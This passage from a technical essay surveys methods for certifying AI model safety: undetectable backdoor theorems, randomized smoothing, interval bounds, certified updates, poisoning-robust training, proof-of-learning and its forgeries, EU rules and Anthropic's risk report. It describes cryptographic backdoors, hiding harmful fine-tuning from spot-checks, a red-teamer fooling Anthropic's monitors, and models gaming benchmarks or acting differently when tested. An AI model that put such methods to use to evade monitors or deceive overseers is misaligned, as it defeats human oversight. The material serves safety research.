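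A second monitor with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 64% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But two classifiers that use the same features of the weights would probably share many mistakes.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the size of the problem. The paper's two main results differ in what the tester can see.

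The first applies to any machine-learning model but assumes the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it behaves as before. Without the key, a tester has essentially no chance of finding an input that reveals the backdoor, although someone who inspected the weights might notice the signature check.

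The second result holds even if the tester has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It covers certain algorithms that learn from random features, which fix some weights at random values and train only the layer that combines the resulting features. The attacker uses the required algorithm and data but secretly draws the random numbers from a rigged source. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof doesn't cover language models, whose training normally adjusts every layer, so it leaves open whether they are vulnerable.

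Where the second result applies, no efficient check of the finished weights can pass, say, 90% of honest models and only 1% of backdoored ones, because the theorem rules out any efficient way to distinguish the two groups. An efficient check that almost never passes a backdoored model must therefore reject almost every honest one too. The honest models may still form a region of weight space, but not one with a simple description that a tester could use.

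A 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, cited by Kabra and colleagues, brings the negative theory closer to language models. It builds cryptographic circuits into transformers so that nobody can efficiently activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger. This doesn't necessarily hide the backdoor itself, since inspection might still reveal an unusual circuit. Kabra and colleagues think that detecting such backdoors would require a reader that can carry out parts of the target model's computation.

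These theorems limit what a developer can guarantee against an attacker who designs the weights to escape detection. They don't rule out a test for accidental misbehaviour, because ordinary fine-tuning on bad data involves no secret key and isn't designed to make the weights resemble those of an honest model. The second result also requires the attacker to control the random numbers, so a developer who generates them in a way that others can verify would block that attack without having to detect anything in the weights.

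## Proofs that every model in a region meets a specification

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that every model in a stated set meets a stated specification, whereas a detector only estimates whether a model is likely to misbehave. Testing can't provide this guarantee because it covers only sampled models. If 300 random models from a region all pass a safety test, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the region fails it. But fine-tuning may still lead to the failing models, as it did around Qwen2.5-7B.

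A specification precise enough for a proof must define which inputs it covers, which outputs are acceptable for each, and whether the model must succeed on every input or only on average. For a model that writes text, it must also define how the model chooses its tokens. Wicker and colleagues describe the safe outputs by linear constraints on the network's final layer. For example, the constraint z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 means that the network never scores option 2 above option 1.

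### A guarantee from noise tolerance

Randomized smoothing turns tolerance of random noise into a guarantee. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers against small changes to their inputs, and Chen and colleagues apply it to weights. Let S(θ) be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model with weights θ handles safely. Let p be the average of S(θ + ε), where ε adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The theorem limits how far p can fall when fine-tuning moves the weights a distance r.

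In the worst case, the safe models lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Every model on the near side scores 1 and every model beyond it scores 0. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that no other score with the same starting average can lose more. Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. For the average to equal p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the starting model. The move brings the model r closer to it, so the new average is

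Φ((σΦ⁻¹(p) − r) / σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For any other score, and for a move of length r in any direction, the noise-averaged score is at least this high.

Chen and colleagues apply the formula to Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench with σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the formula guarantees a score above 0.5 only for moves shorter than 1.28 × 0.003 = 0.0038. With p = 0.94, the limit would be 0.0047.

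| Length of the move | Guaranteed noise-averaged score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 (fine-tuning on AdvBench) | Effectively 0 |

Chen and colleagues list 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region, but at that distance their formula guarantees a score of only 0.02. An appendix gives the noise level as 0.03 instead of 0.003, which would raise the limit to 0.038. Even 0.038 is about half the distance the weights moved in the shortest fine-tuning run they measured.

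More testing would not extend the limit much. The estimate of p comes from 100,000 noisy trials, with 99% confidence. Even if every trial had been safe, the lower bound on p would have been only about 0.99995, which gives a limit of 0.012 for σ = 0.003.

Noise with σ = 0.003 has a typical length of 251, about 65,000 times the limit of 0.0038, but it moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction. Suppose a model is safe if it has moved less than 0.0038 along some direction u, and unsafe otherwise. The noise leaves it safe 90% of the time. If the model first moves 0.0039 along u, the same noise leaves it unsafe more than half the time. The values of p and σ don't rule out such a model, so no proof that uses only these two numbers can give a better guarantee.

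The fine-tuning run on AdvBench is 18 times as long as the limit, and the gentler of the two runs on Alpaca is 65 times as long. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning rarely follows the worst direction, so a run can leave the guaranteed region without doing any harm. The theorem can't be used to tell such runs from harmful ones.

### What the smoothing guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the noise-averaged score, so the fine-tuned model itself could still be unsafe. To use the theorem, a developer would have to add fresh noise to the weights before running the model. Even then, an average of 0.5 could mean that half of the noisy copies are completely unsafe. A second theorem by Chen and colleagues limits how far a single noisy copy can fall below the average, but it depends on the maximum rate at which the score S changes with the weights. Under greedy decoding, S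 changes in jumps, so this rate is unbounded.

The theorem limits learning as well as forgetting. Because 1 − S is also a score between 0 and 1, a noise-averaged score that starts at p can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). If the weights move a distance σ, a safety score of 0.99 could fall to no less than 0.91, and a score of 0.30 on a new task could rise to no more than 0.68. Chen and colleagues infer that a model already good at old tasks can gain more than it loses.

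They also expect larger models to tolerate more noise and to need smaller weight changes to learn something new. Fine-tuning might then stay inside the guaranteed region, though they acknowledge that this is not yet true of current models. If they are right, harmful fine-tuning could also stay inside the region, and the model would remain safe only because the added noise disrupted what it had learned from that fine-tuning.

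The guarantee also applies only to its benchmark, so a high score on AdvBench provides no guarantee against jailbreaks outside it. Chen and colleagues try to extend the result to altered prompts. Replacing one token with another has the same effect on the first layer as changing the original token's embedding weights, so the distance between the two embeddings can take the place of r. This works for near-duplicates, such as a word with and without a space before it. Chen and colleagues describe the analysis as heuristic, and it doesn't cover attacks that change how the text splits into tokens.

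### Safe boxes in Bayesian networks

A more direct method is to calculate limits on the outputs of all the models in a set. Wicker and colleagues developed it for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed setting. The probability that a network drawn from this distribution is safe equals the probability that the distribution assigns to the maximal safe set of weights. They find a lower bound on it in four steps:

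- Draw a set of weights from the distribution and build a box around it.
- Calculate limits on the outputs for every input that the specification covers and every set of weights in the box.
- Keep the box if these limits satisfy the specification.
- Repeat, merge the boxes that overlap, and add up the probabilities of the boxes that remain.

They use many boxes because the safe set is generally not connected.

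One test used a network with about 7,200 weights that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The specification required "descend" to be the top-scoring advice throughout a given set of encounters. In 136 seconds, the method proved that a network drawn from the distribution meets this specification with a probability of at least 97.4%. A version that tracks sloping limits instead of fixed ones raised the figure to 98.0%, but took 723 seconds. The remaining 2% could be unsafe or just unproven. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds boxes of weights that provably violate the specification, which also gives an upper bound on that probability.

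Wicker and colleagues also certified classifiers of handwritten digits with close to a million weights. In a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the lower bound was within 5% of an estimate from random samples. However, the certificates covered image changes 25 times smaller for networks with two hidden layers than for networks with one.

When there are many weights, a box must be wide in every direction to contain most of the distribution. If a box includes 99% of the distribution for each of a million independent weights, the whole box has a probability of 0.99 to the power of a million, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. For a single box centred on the average weights to have a probability of 90%, it must extend about 5.3 standard deviations either side of the average for every weight. The method therefore works best when the distribution is narrow compared with the changes that the specification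 tolerates.

*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) certifies boxes of weights as safe for networks that control a system indefinitely. The controller rejects any weights it draws from outside the certified boxes. The paper describes boxes as a somewhat restrictive shape and leaves more general shapes to future work.

### Interval bounds with two weights

The standard way to check a box is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. Take the earlier network with output w₂w₁x, set x = 1, and let each weight lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The hidden value w₁x then lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The smallest and largest values of the product w₂ · (w₁x) occur at corners of the box:

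0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

If the specification allows outputs from 0.81 to 1.21, this short calculation proves that all of the infinitely many models in the box meet it.

The box covers very little of the safe set. The band of safe models around the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has infinite area. Our box has an area of 0.04, which is the largest possible for a box that contains (1, 1) and meets the specification.

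Interval bounds can also fail to prove something true. Suppose the network subtracts its hidden value h = w₁x from its output, giving w₂h − h. The method has already found that w₂h lies between 0.81 and 1.21 and h between 0.9 and 1.1, so it calculates

0.81 − 1.1 = −0.29 and 1.21 − 0.9 = 0.31.

The true range is only −0.11 to 0.11, because the output equals h(w₂ − 1). The interval calculation treats the two appearances of h as if they could have different values. If the specification allowed outputs between −0.2 and 0.2, every model in the box would meet it, but this method could not prove it. Transformers repeatedly recombine values from the same earlier layer, so these overestimates can build up.

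### Keeping updates inside a certified region

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use these bounds to limit later training. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure a model's error on an input x with correct label y, and let δ be the highest acceptable average error. They look for a connected region T that contains the current model and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

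They call such a region a locally invariant domain. A region containing only the current model qualifies if the model's error is low enough, but it allows no updates, so they look for the largest region that qualifies.

Finding the largest region is intractable when it can have any shape. The experiments therefore use boxes, although the framework also allows zonotopes, which can have slanted sides. The experiments also replace the average over all possible inputs with the average over a sample, and the true worst error in the box with its interval bound. Using boxes and interval bounds can only make the certified region smaller than necessary.

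Sampling could make the region too large, so the certificate needs a margin. For an error between 0 and 1, N examples and a probability β of being wrong, the margin is

√(log(1/β) / (2N)).

With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin for sampling error is 4.8 percentage points, so certifying an error of at most 20% requires a bound of 15.2% or lower on the sample. This calculation is valid only if the examples were not used to choose the box.

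The search for a box balances its size against the specification by using the objective

size(T) + λ(δ − bound on the average error).

The search adjusts the sides of the box to increase this quantity. It raises the penalty λ when the bound exceeds δ and lowers it when the bound is below δ. Accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct label instead. The search can also finish with a box that slightly violates the specification. A final calculation therefore bounds the actual accuracy over the whole box before the certificate is issued.

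Larger boxes were not better for learning. As the search continued, it widened the intervals for weights that hardly affect the output and left little room to change the weights that the next task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search. In later training, they choose the box closest to the proposed weights or the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

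To keep an update inside a box, the researchers move each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. In the two-weight example, an update to (1.3, 1.05) would give an output of 1.365, which is too high. This projection changes the weights to (1.1, 1.05), which give 1.155. An update to (1.3, 0.8) would give an acceptable output of 1.04, but projection still changes it to (1.1, 0.9), because the proof doesn't cover models outside the box. For several tasks, the researchers keep the weights within the overlap of the tasks' boxes.

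The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, including data chosen to cause harm, provided that whoever runs the training applies the projection. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could enforce this, but a user who downloads the weights could skip the projection.

### Tests of certified updates

The method has certified all the weights only in a small image classifier.

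| Test | Task | Weights that the certificate lets change |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | Learn ten handwritten digits, two at a time | All weights of a network with two small convolutional layers and a dense layer |
| Split-CIFAR10 | Learn ten classes of photograph, two at a time | Only the classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet18 |
| Hate speech | Adapt a classifier to five new datasets | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model |
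| Sentiment | Adapt an English classifier to other languages | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model |

In the hardest Split-MNIST setting, where the network must distinguish all the digits it has seen so far, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report accuracy competitive with uncertified methods for avoiding forgetting. Storing examples from earlier tasks improved the results. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 to find the certified region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet, an earlier method that shrinks a large box until it meets an accuracy threshold, took 70 seconds.

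A certified region can leave a network with little room to learn. In a two-task version of the hardest setting, an ordinary box gave 20% accuracy on the second task. The researchers then used a few examples of the second task to identify the weights it needed, and froze the other 82.5% of the weights. This raised accuracy to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points over repeated runs. Without examples of the second task, the best result was 39%. Freezing most weights probably helps because the interval bound has to allow for every combination of values that the unfrozen weights can take.

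The language-model tests cover only a small part of the system, a linear layer that classifies the list of numbers the language model produces for each text. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers, a layer with two outputs has 6,146 weights. The researchers obtained useful lower bounds on the original task's accuracy for several language models, usually with little loss of performance on the new task.

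Interval bounds are much less loose for a single linear layer than for a deep network. They are exact for each text taken separately, although the worst weights for one text may not be the worst for another. The language model itself stays frozen, so these results don't show whether the method could certify ordinary fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model.

### Why large models are difficult

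Interval bounds get looser as networks become wider and deeper. Consider a neuron with 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, whose incoming weights can each change by up to 0.001. If every weight moved by the full amount in the same direction, the neuron's total input would change by 4.1. If each moved by that amount in a random direction, the typical change would be 0.064. The bound must cover the larger figure, and the next layer's bound is then computed as if all the neurons could reach their extremes together. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may get intervals so narrow that their weights are effectively frozen.

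Calculating exact bounds instead is impractical for large networks. Wicker and colleagues note that deciding whether even one fixed network is safe for every input in a set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

Even with perfect bounds, the safe region would be thin in some directions. If the run on AdvBench had spread its movement of 0.071 evenly over seven billion weights, each would have changed by 0.00000085. A box that allowed every weight to change by that much would contain the harmful fine-tuned model. A certified box that excludes this model must keep at least some weights closer to their starting values than the harmful run did.

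### Writing "does not deceive" as a specification

All the specifications in these experiments concern numerical outputs, the highest-scoring option, or accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define φ broadly enough to include alignment, but every property they test is a form of accuracy. Accuracy can be measured because each input has a correct label. The aircraft specifications similarly define which advice is acceptable in which encounters.

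Deception is harder to define in terms of inputs and outputs. If an AI agent reports that a backup has finished, the statement may be honest, mistaken or deceptive, depending on what happened and what information the agent had. A list of acceptable sentences can't distinguish these cases. A specification could instead require accurate answers to factual questions, but it would then count honest mistakes as failures and could miss misleading answers that are literally true, such as a report that nine tests passed with no mention of a tenth that failed.

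With a judge model as φ, the specification could cover open-ended text. The certificate would then guarantee a favourable verdict from the judge, even where that verdict was wrong. The proof would also have to cover every response that any model in the region could produce. If the logit intervals leave two possible tokens at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible responses, and each token affects the ones that follow.

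A specification could also compare the model's statements with its internal state, using a classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model treats a claim as true. But the classifier would have to work for every model in the region. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents information, so a classifier that works on the original model may be wrong about another model in the region. The proof could then be correct even though some of the certified models deceive their users.

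Much narrower properties fit the existing methods. For a fixed list of 500 harmful requests, a specification could require the logit of a token that begins a refusal to exceed every other logit by at least 1. These are linear constraints of the kind Wicker and colleagues use, and they involve only the first token of each response. A model could satisfy them and still comply after an opening apology, or answer a harmful request that isn't on the list.

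## What certifying a training run would take

A developer who says "this training run produced a safe model" is making several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What can support it today |
|---|---|
| Someone has assessed the starting model | Safety tests and expert judgement |
| The recorded run really happened | Saved weights and partial recomputation, recently tested on networks with up to 500,000 weights |
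| The weights stayed within a stated set | Reading the final weights, if the set is as simple as a box |
| Every model in that set meets the specification | Proofs for small networks and single layers, but not for the text a language model writes |

If the final weights are in a box and a proof covers every model in the box, the model meets the specification however the developer trained it. The certified linear layers of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues come closest to this. An auditor could check one on top of OpenAI's text-embedding model without a training record, by comparing 6,146 numbers with their allowed intervals and confirming that the frozen model underneath hasn't changed.

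No such proof exists for a whole language model, so developers have to argue less directly. They can say that the new model is probably safe because the original did well in tests and the run used harmless data. This argument relies on those tests and on an accurate record of the run. It also assumes that training on harmless data preserves safety, which was false in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

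### Every set of weights a run could reach

A developer may not know whether someone has tampered with a few of the training examples. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, compute a region that contains every model the run could produce if someone had altered, removed or replaced up to n examples. Write M(D) for the weights that result from training on a dataset D. They look for a set Θ such that

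M(D′) ∈ Θ for every permitted altered dataset D′.

If every model in Θ meets a specification, tampering within these limits can't produce a model that violates it. The simplest version of the method uses boxes and works alongside ordinary training:

- Start with an interval of zero width around each initial weight.
- For each example in the batch, calculate the range of possible outputs over all weights in the current box, and from this the range of possible gradients.
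- Combine these ranges into limits on the average gradient, allowing for the worst choice of n altered examples.
- Widen or shift each interval to cover every update within those limits, then move on to the next batch.

When training examples can be replaced, a replacement could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the training procedure must clip each entry of each example's gradient to the range [−κ, κ].

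A model with a single weight w, whose output is always w, shows how the box grows. It is trained on ten examples, each with target 1 and loss (w − 1)². Training starts at w = 0 and uses all ten examples at every step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and κ = 2. At the first step, every gradient is −2. If someone has replaced one example, the other nine gradients sum to −18 and the replacement contributes between −2 and 2. The average gradient is therefore between −2 and −1.6, and w moves to between 0.16 and 0.20. The table compares the true range of w with the range that the interval method calculates.

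| Steps | True range of w | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.29 to 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.56 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 0.39 to 1.33 |

The true range eventually settles at 0.89 to 1.11, because training pulls high and low values of w back towards 1. The interval method misses most of this effect, since it combines the highest possible w with the gradient for the lowest. If the specification required an output above 0.5 after ten steps, every reachable model would meet that requirement, but the method couldn't prove that they do.

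Sosnin and colleagues report the same difficulty in real networks. Useful guarantees often required larger batches, in which each altered example has less influence, or fewer passes through the data. The bounds are also especially loose for multi-class cross-entropy, the loss developers normally use to train language models. Calculating the bounds typically adds less than a twofold overhead to training.

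They also give an exact version, which treats the weights at every training step as unknowns in one large optimisation problem. For a model with seven billion weights trained for 1,000 steps, the problem would have seven trillion unknowns, and problems of this type are NP-hard. Looser versions, and versions that consider only a few recent steps at a time, need less computation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) presents an earlier form of the approach and reports success on tasks including autonomous driving and medical image classification, neither of which involves generating text.

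The guarantee covers only tampering with the data. If all 6,000 training examples contain bad medical advice, a tight bound would show that changing a few of them makes little difference, but the model would still be misaligned. A bound on the weights also has to be combined with a proof about outputs. Sosnin and colleagues note that methods for removing the influence of particular data often certify that two models' weights are close, which doesn't directly guarantee anything about the models' predictions.

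The method also assumes that the order of the data, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate are fixed. Someone outside the company who wanted to rely on the result would need evidence that the run had used the same ones.

### Checking a training record

Jia and colleagues proposed a way to provide such evidence in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to help developers prove that they had trained a model that was later stolen, and check training outsourced to other computers. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data it used in between. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and measures the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if this distance is at most a tolerance δ.

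The verifier needs some tolerance, δ, because low-level randomness prevents the computation from being repeated exactly. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier sets δ above the error from this randomness but far below the distance between two separately trained models. Many different checkpoints can still pass, so *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) concludes that the check shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible.

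Even a small tolerance could let a harmful change through. Errors in an honest run tend to point in different directions, but a dishonest trainer could push the weights the same way in every segment. If δ were 0.001, the trainer could move the weights 0.071 in 71 segments, as far as fine-tuning on AdvBench moved Qwen2.5-7B.

A trainer might also exploit the choice of segments. The verification procedure in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) checks the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, so a forger who knows this could keep the fabricated changes small. The record may also list false data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forgeries that replace some training examples with others while keeping the weight updates almost identical, so a matching update doesn't prove that the trainer used the listed data.

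Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed some of these problems. They have the trainer commit to a random seed before the run, which leaves less freedom to choose the randomness later to suit a forgery. They also check for overfitting, because models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the data listed in the record, the record may be false. These checks caught every attack then known from the research on proof of learning. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), proof of learning still had to be made practical for very large training runs and robust to attackers.

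A more recent system comes from Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the checkpoints from that pass. The verifier then chooses segments using random numbers that didn't exist when the trainer published the fingerprint, so the trainer can't prepare only the segments that the verifier will check. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of catching the trainer is at least

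1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

When half the segments are fabricated, five checks give a 97% chance of catching at least one. When only 1% are fabricated, it takes 299 checks to reach 95%.

This makes spot-checks much better at catching an invented run than a short harmful addition to a real one. Chen and colleagues needed only 10 steps of fine-tuning on AdvBench to find a direction along which Qwen2.5-7B lost its safety. Suppose a trainer hides 10 such steps in a run of 10,000, and each segment is 10 steps long. The verifier would have to recompute 950 of the 1,000 segments to have a 95% chance of finding the harmful one. Always checking the last few segments would help, since later training is less likely to have undone a change made there.

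Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, using 2,700 training runs. The dishonest runs had reversed gradients, false labels or fabricated records. The system's F1 score was between 0.91 and 0.98, and it rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Verification used 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing resources of retraining the network, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model and compares the statistics of its gradients with those in the record. But this comparison couldn't detect a fabricated record whose statistics were copied from genuine training. Most of the system's accuracy came from recomputing segments, which took under 1.5 seconds per submission. For a much larger model, it might therefore be better to skip the reference model and recompute more segments.

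Even a perfect record establishes only how a model was made. If a developer had kept an honest record while fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, every segment would have passed, and the model would still have become broadly misaligned. The record would help investigators afterwards by showing them which data to examine.

### Modified models in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so regulators need a rule for when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities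 or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

If someone modifying a model doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Few current modifications are likely to reach the threshold.

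The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that those who cross the threshold have to document only the modification and the new training data, not the whole model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the FAQ, the Commission enforces providers' duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026.

Under the guidelines, however, any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, and if the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout. The compute threshold therefore matters mainly when someone else does the fine-tuning.

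Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven to be comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on a personal wiki, the comparison is with another model already shown to comply and is based partly on similar benchmark performance. An assessment of one model can therefore reduce the testing that another receives.

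### Whether compute or similarity can stand in for testing

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a developer trains a model with seven billion weights on three trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this takes about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, just above the Commission's indicative minimum for a general-purpose model. Someone who trained all the weights further would need a trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. At 200 tokens each, the 6,000 examples of bad medical advice that Soligo and colleagues used come to 1.2 million tokens, or about 1/830,000 of that trillion. Peng and colleagues broke Llama-2's safety with 10 harmful examples.

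The Commission set the threshold high to spare most people who adapt existing models from the duties of a provider. That is a reasonable way to allocate paperwork, but staying below the threshold isn't evidence that a modified model is still safe.

Measuring similarity between models has problems too, whether we compare their evaluation results, weights or outputs. A model can pass an ordinary evaluation and still misbehave under adversarial prompts, as the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did. A short distance between two models' weights doesn't rule out a harmful change, and neither does a small divergence between their outputs on the tested prompts.

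A developer could instead repeat the safety tests after every modification, however short. This would have caught the damage from Peng and colleagues' 10 examples, though it could still miss a backdoor. A similarity rule would be easier to defend if it covered only modifications shown not to harm safety, such as changes within a certified box.

### What Anthropic's risk assessment relies on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows what a leading developer offers in place of a certificate. To argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, Anthropic draws on four kinds of evidence:

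- experience with its earlier models
- experience with training processes that people designed to be adversarial
- the particular processes that produced the current models
- an alignment assessment of those models

Anthropic also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing would probably prevent a catastrophe. None of the argument's main claims is about a model's location in weight space.

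METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic argued its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Like a certified region, such a scope is meant to let one assessment cover a set of models, but it is justified by an argument about risk rather than a proof about every model in the set.

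*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment of the August report for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That argument will become weaker as models improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

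The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the published review has no redactions, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

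METR had tested that monitoring more directly earlier in the year. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concludes that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, but this depends on models writing their plans where monitors can read them.

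Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them. A verified training record could show whether the training data included benchmark questions or close copies of them, but not whether the model had learned to recognise tests and behave differently during them.
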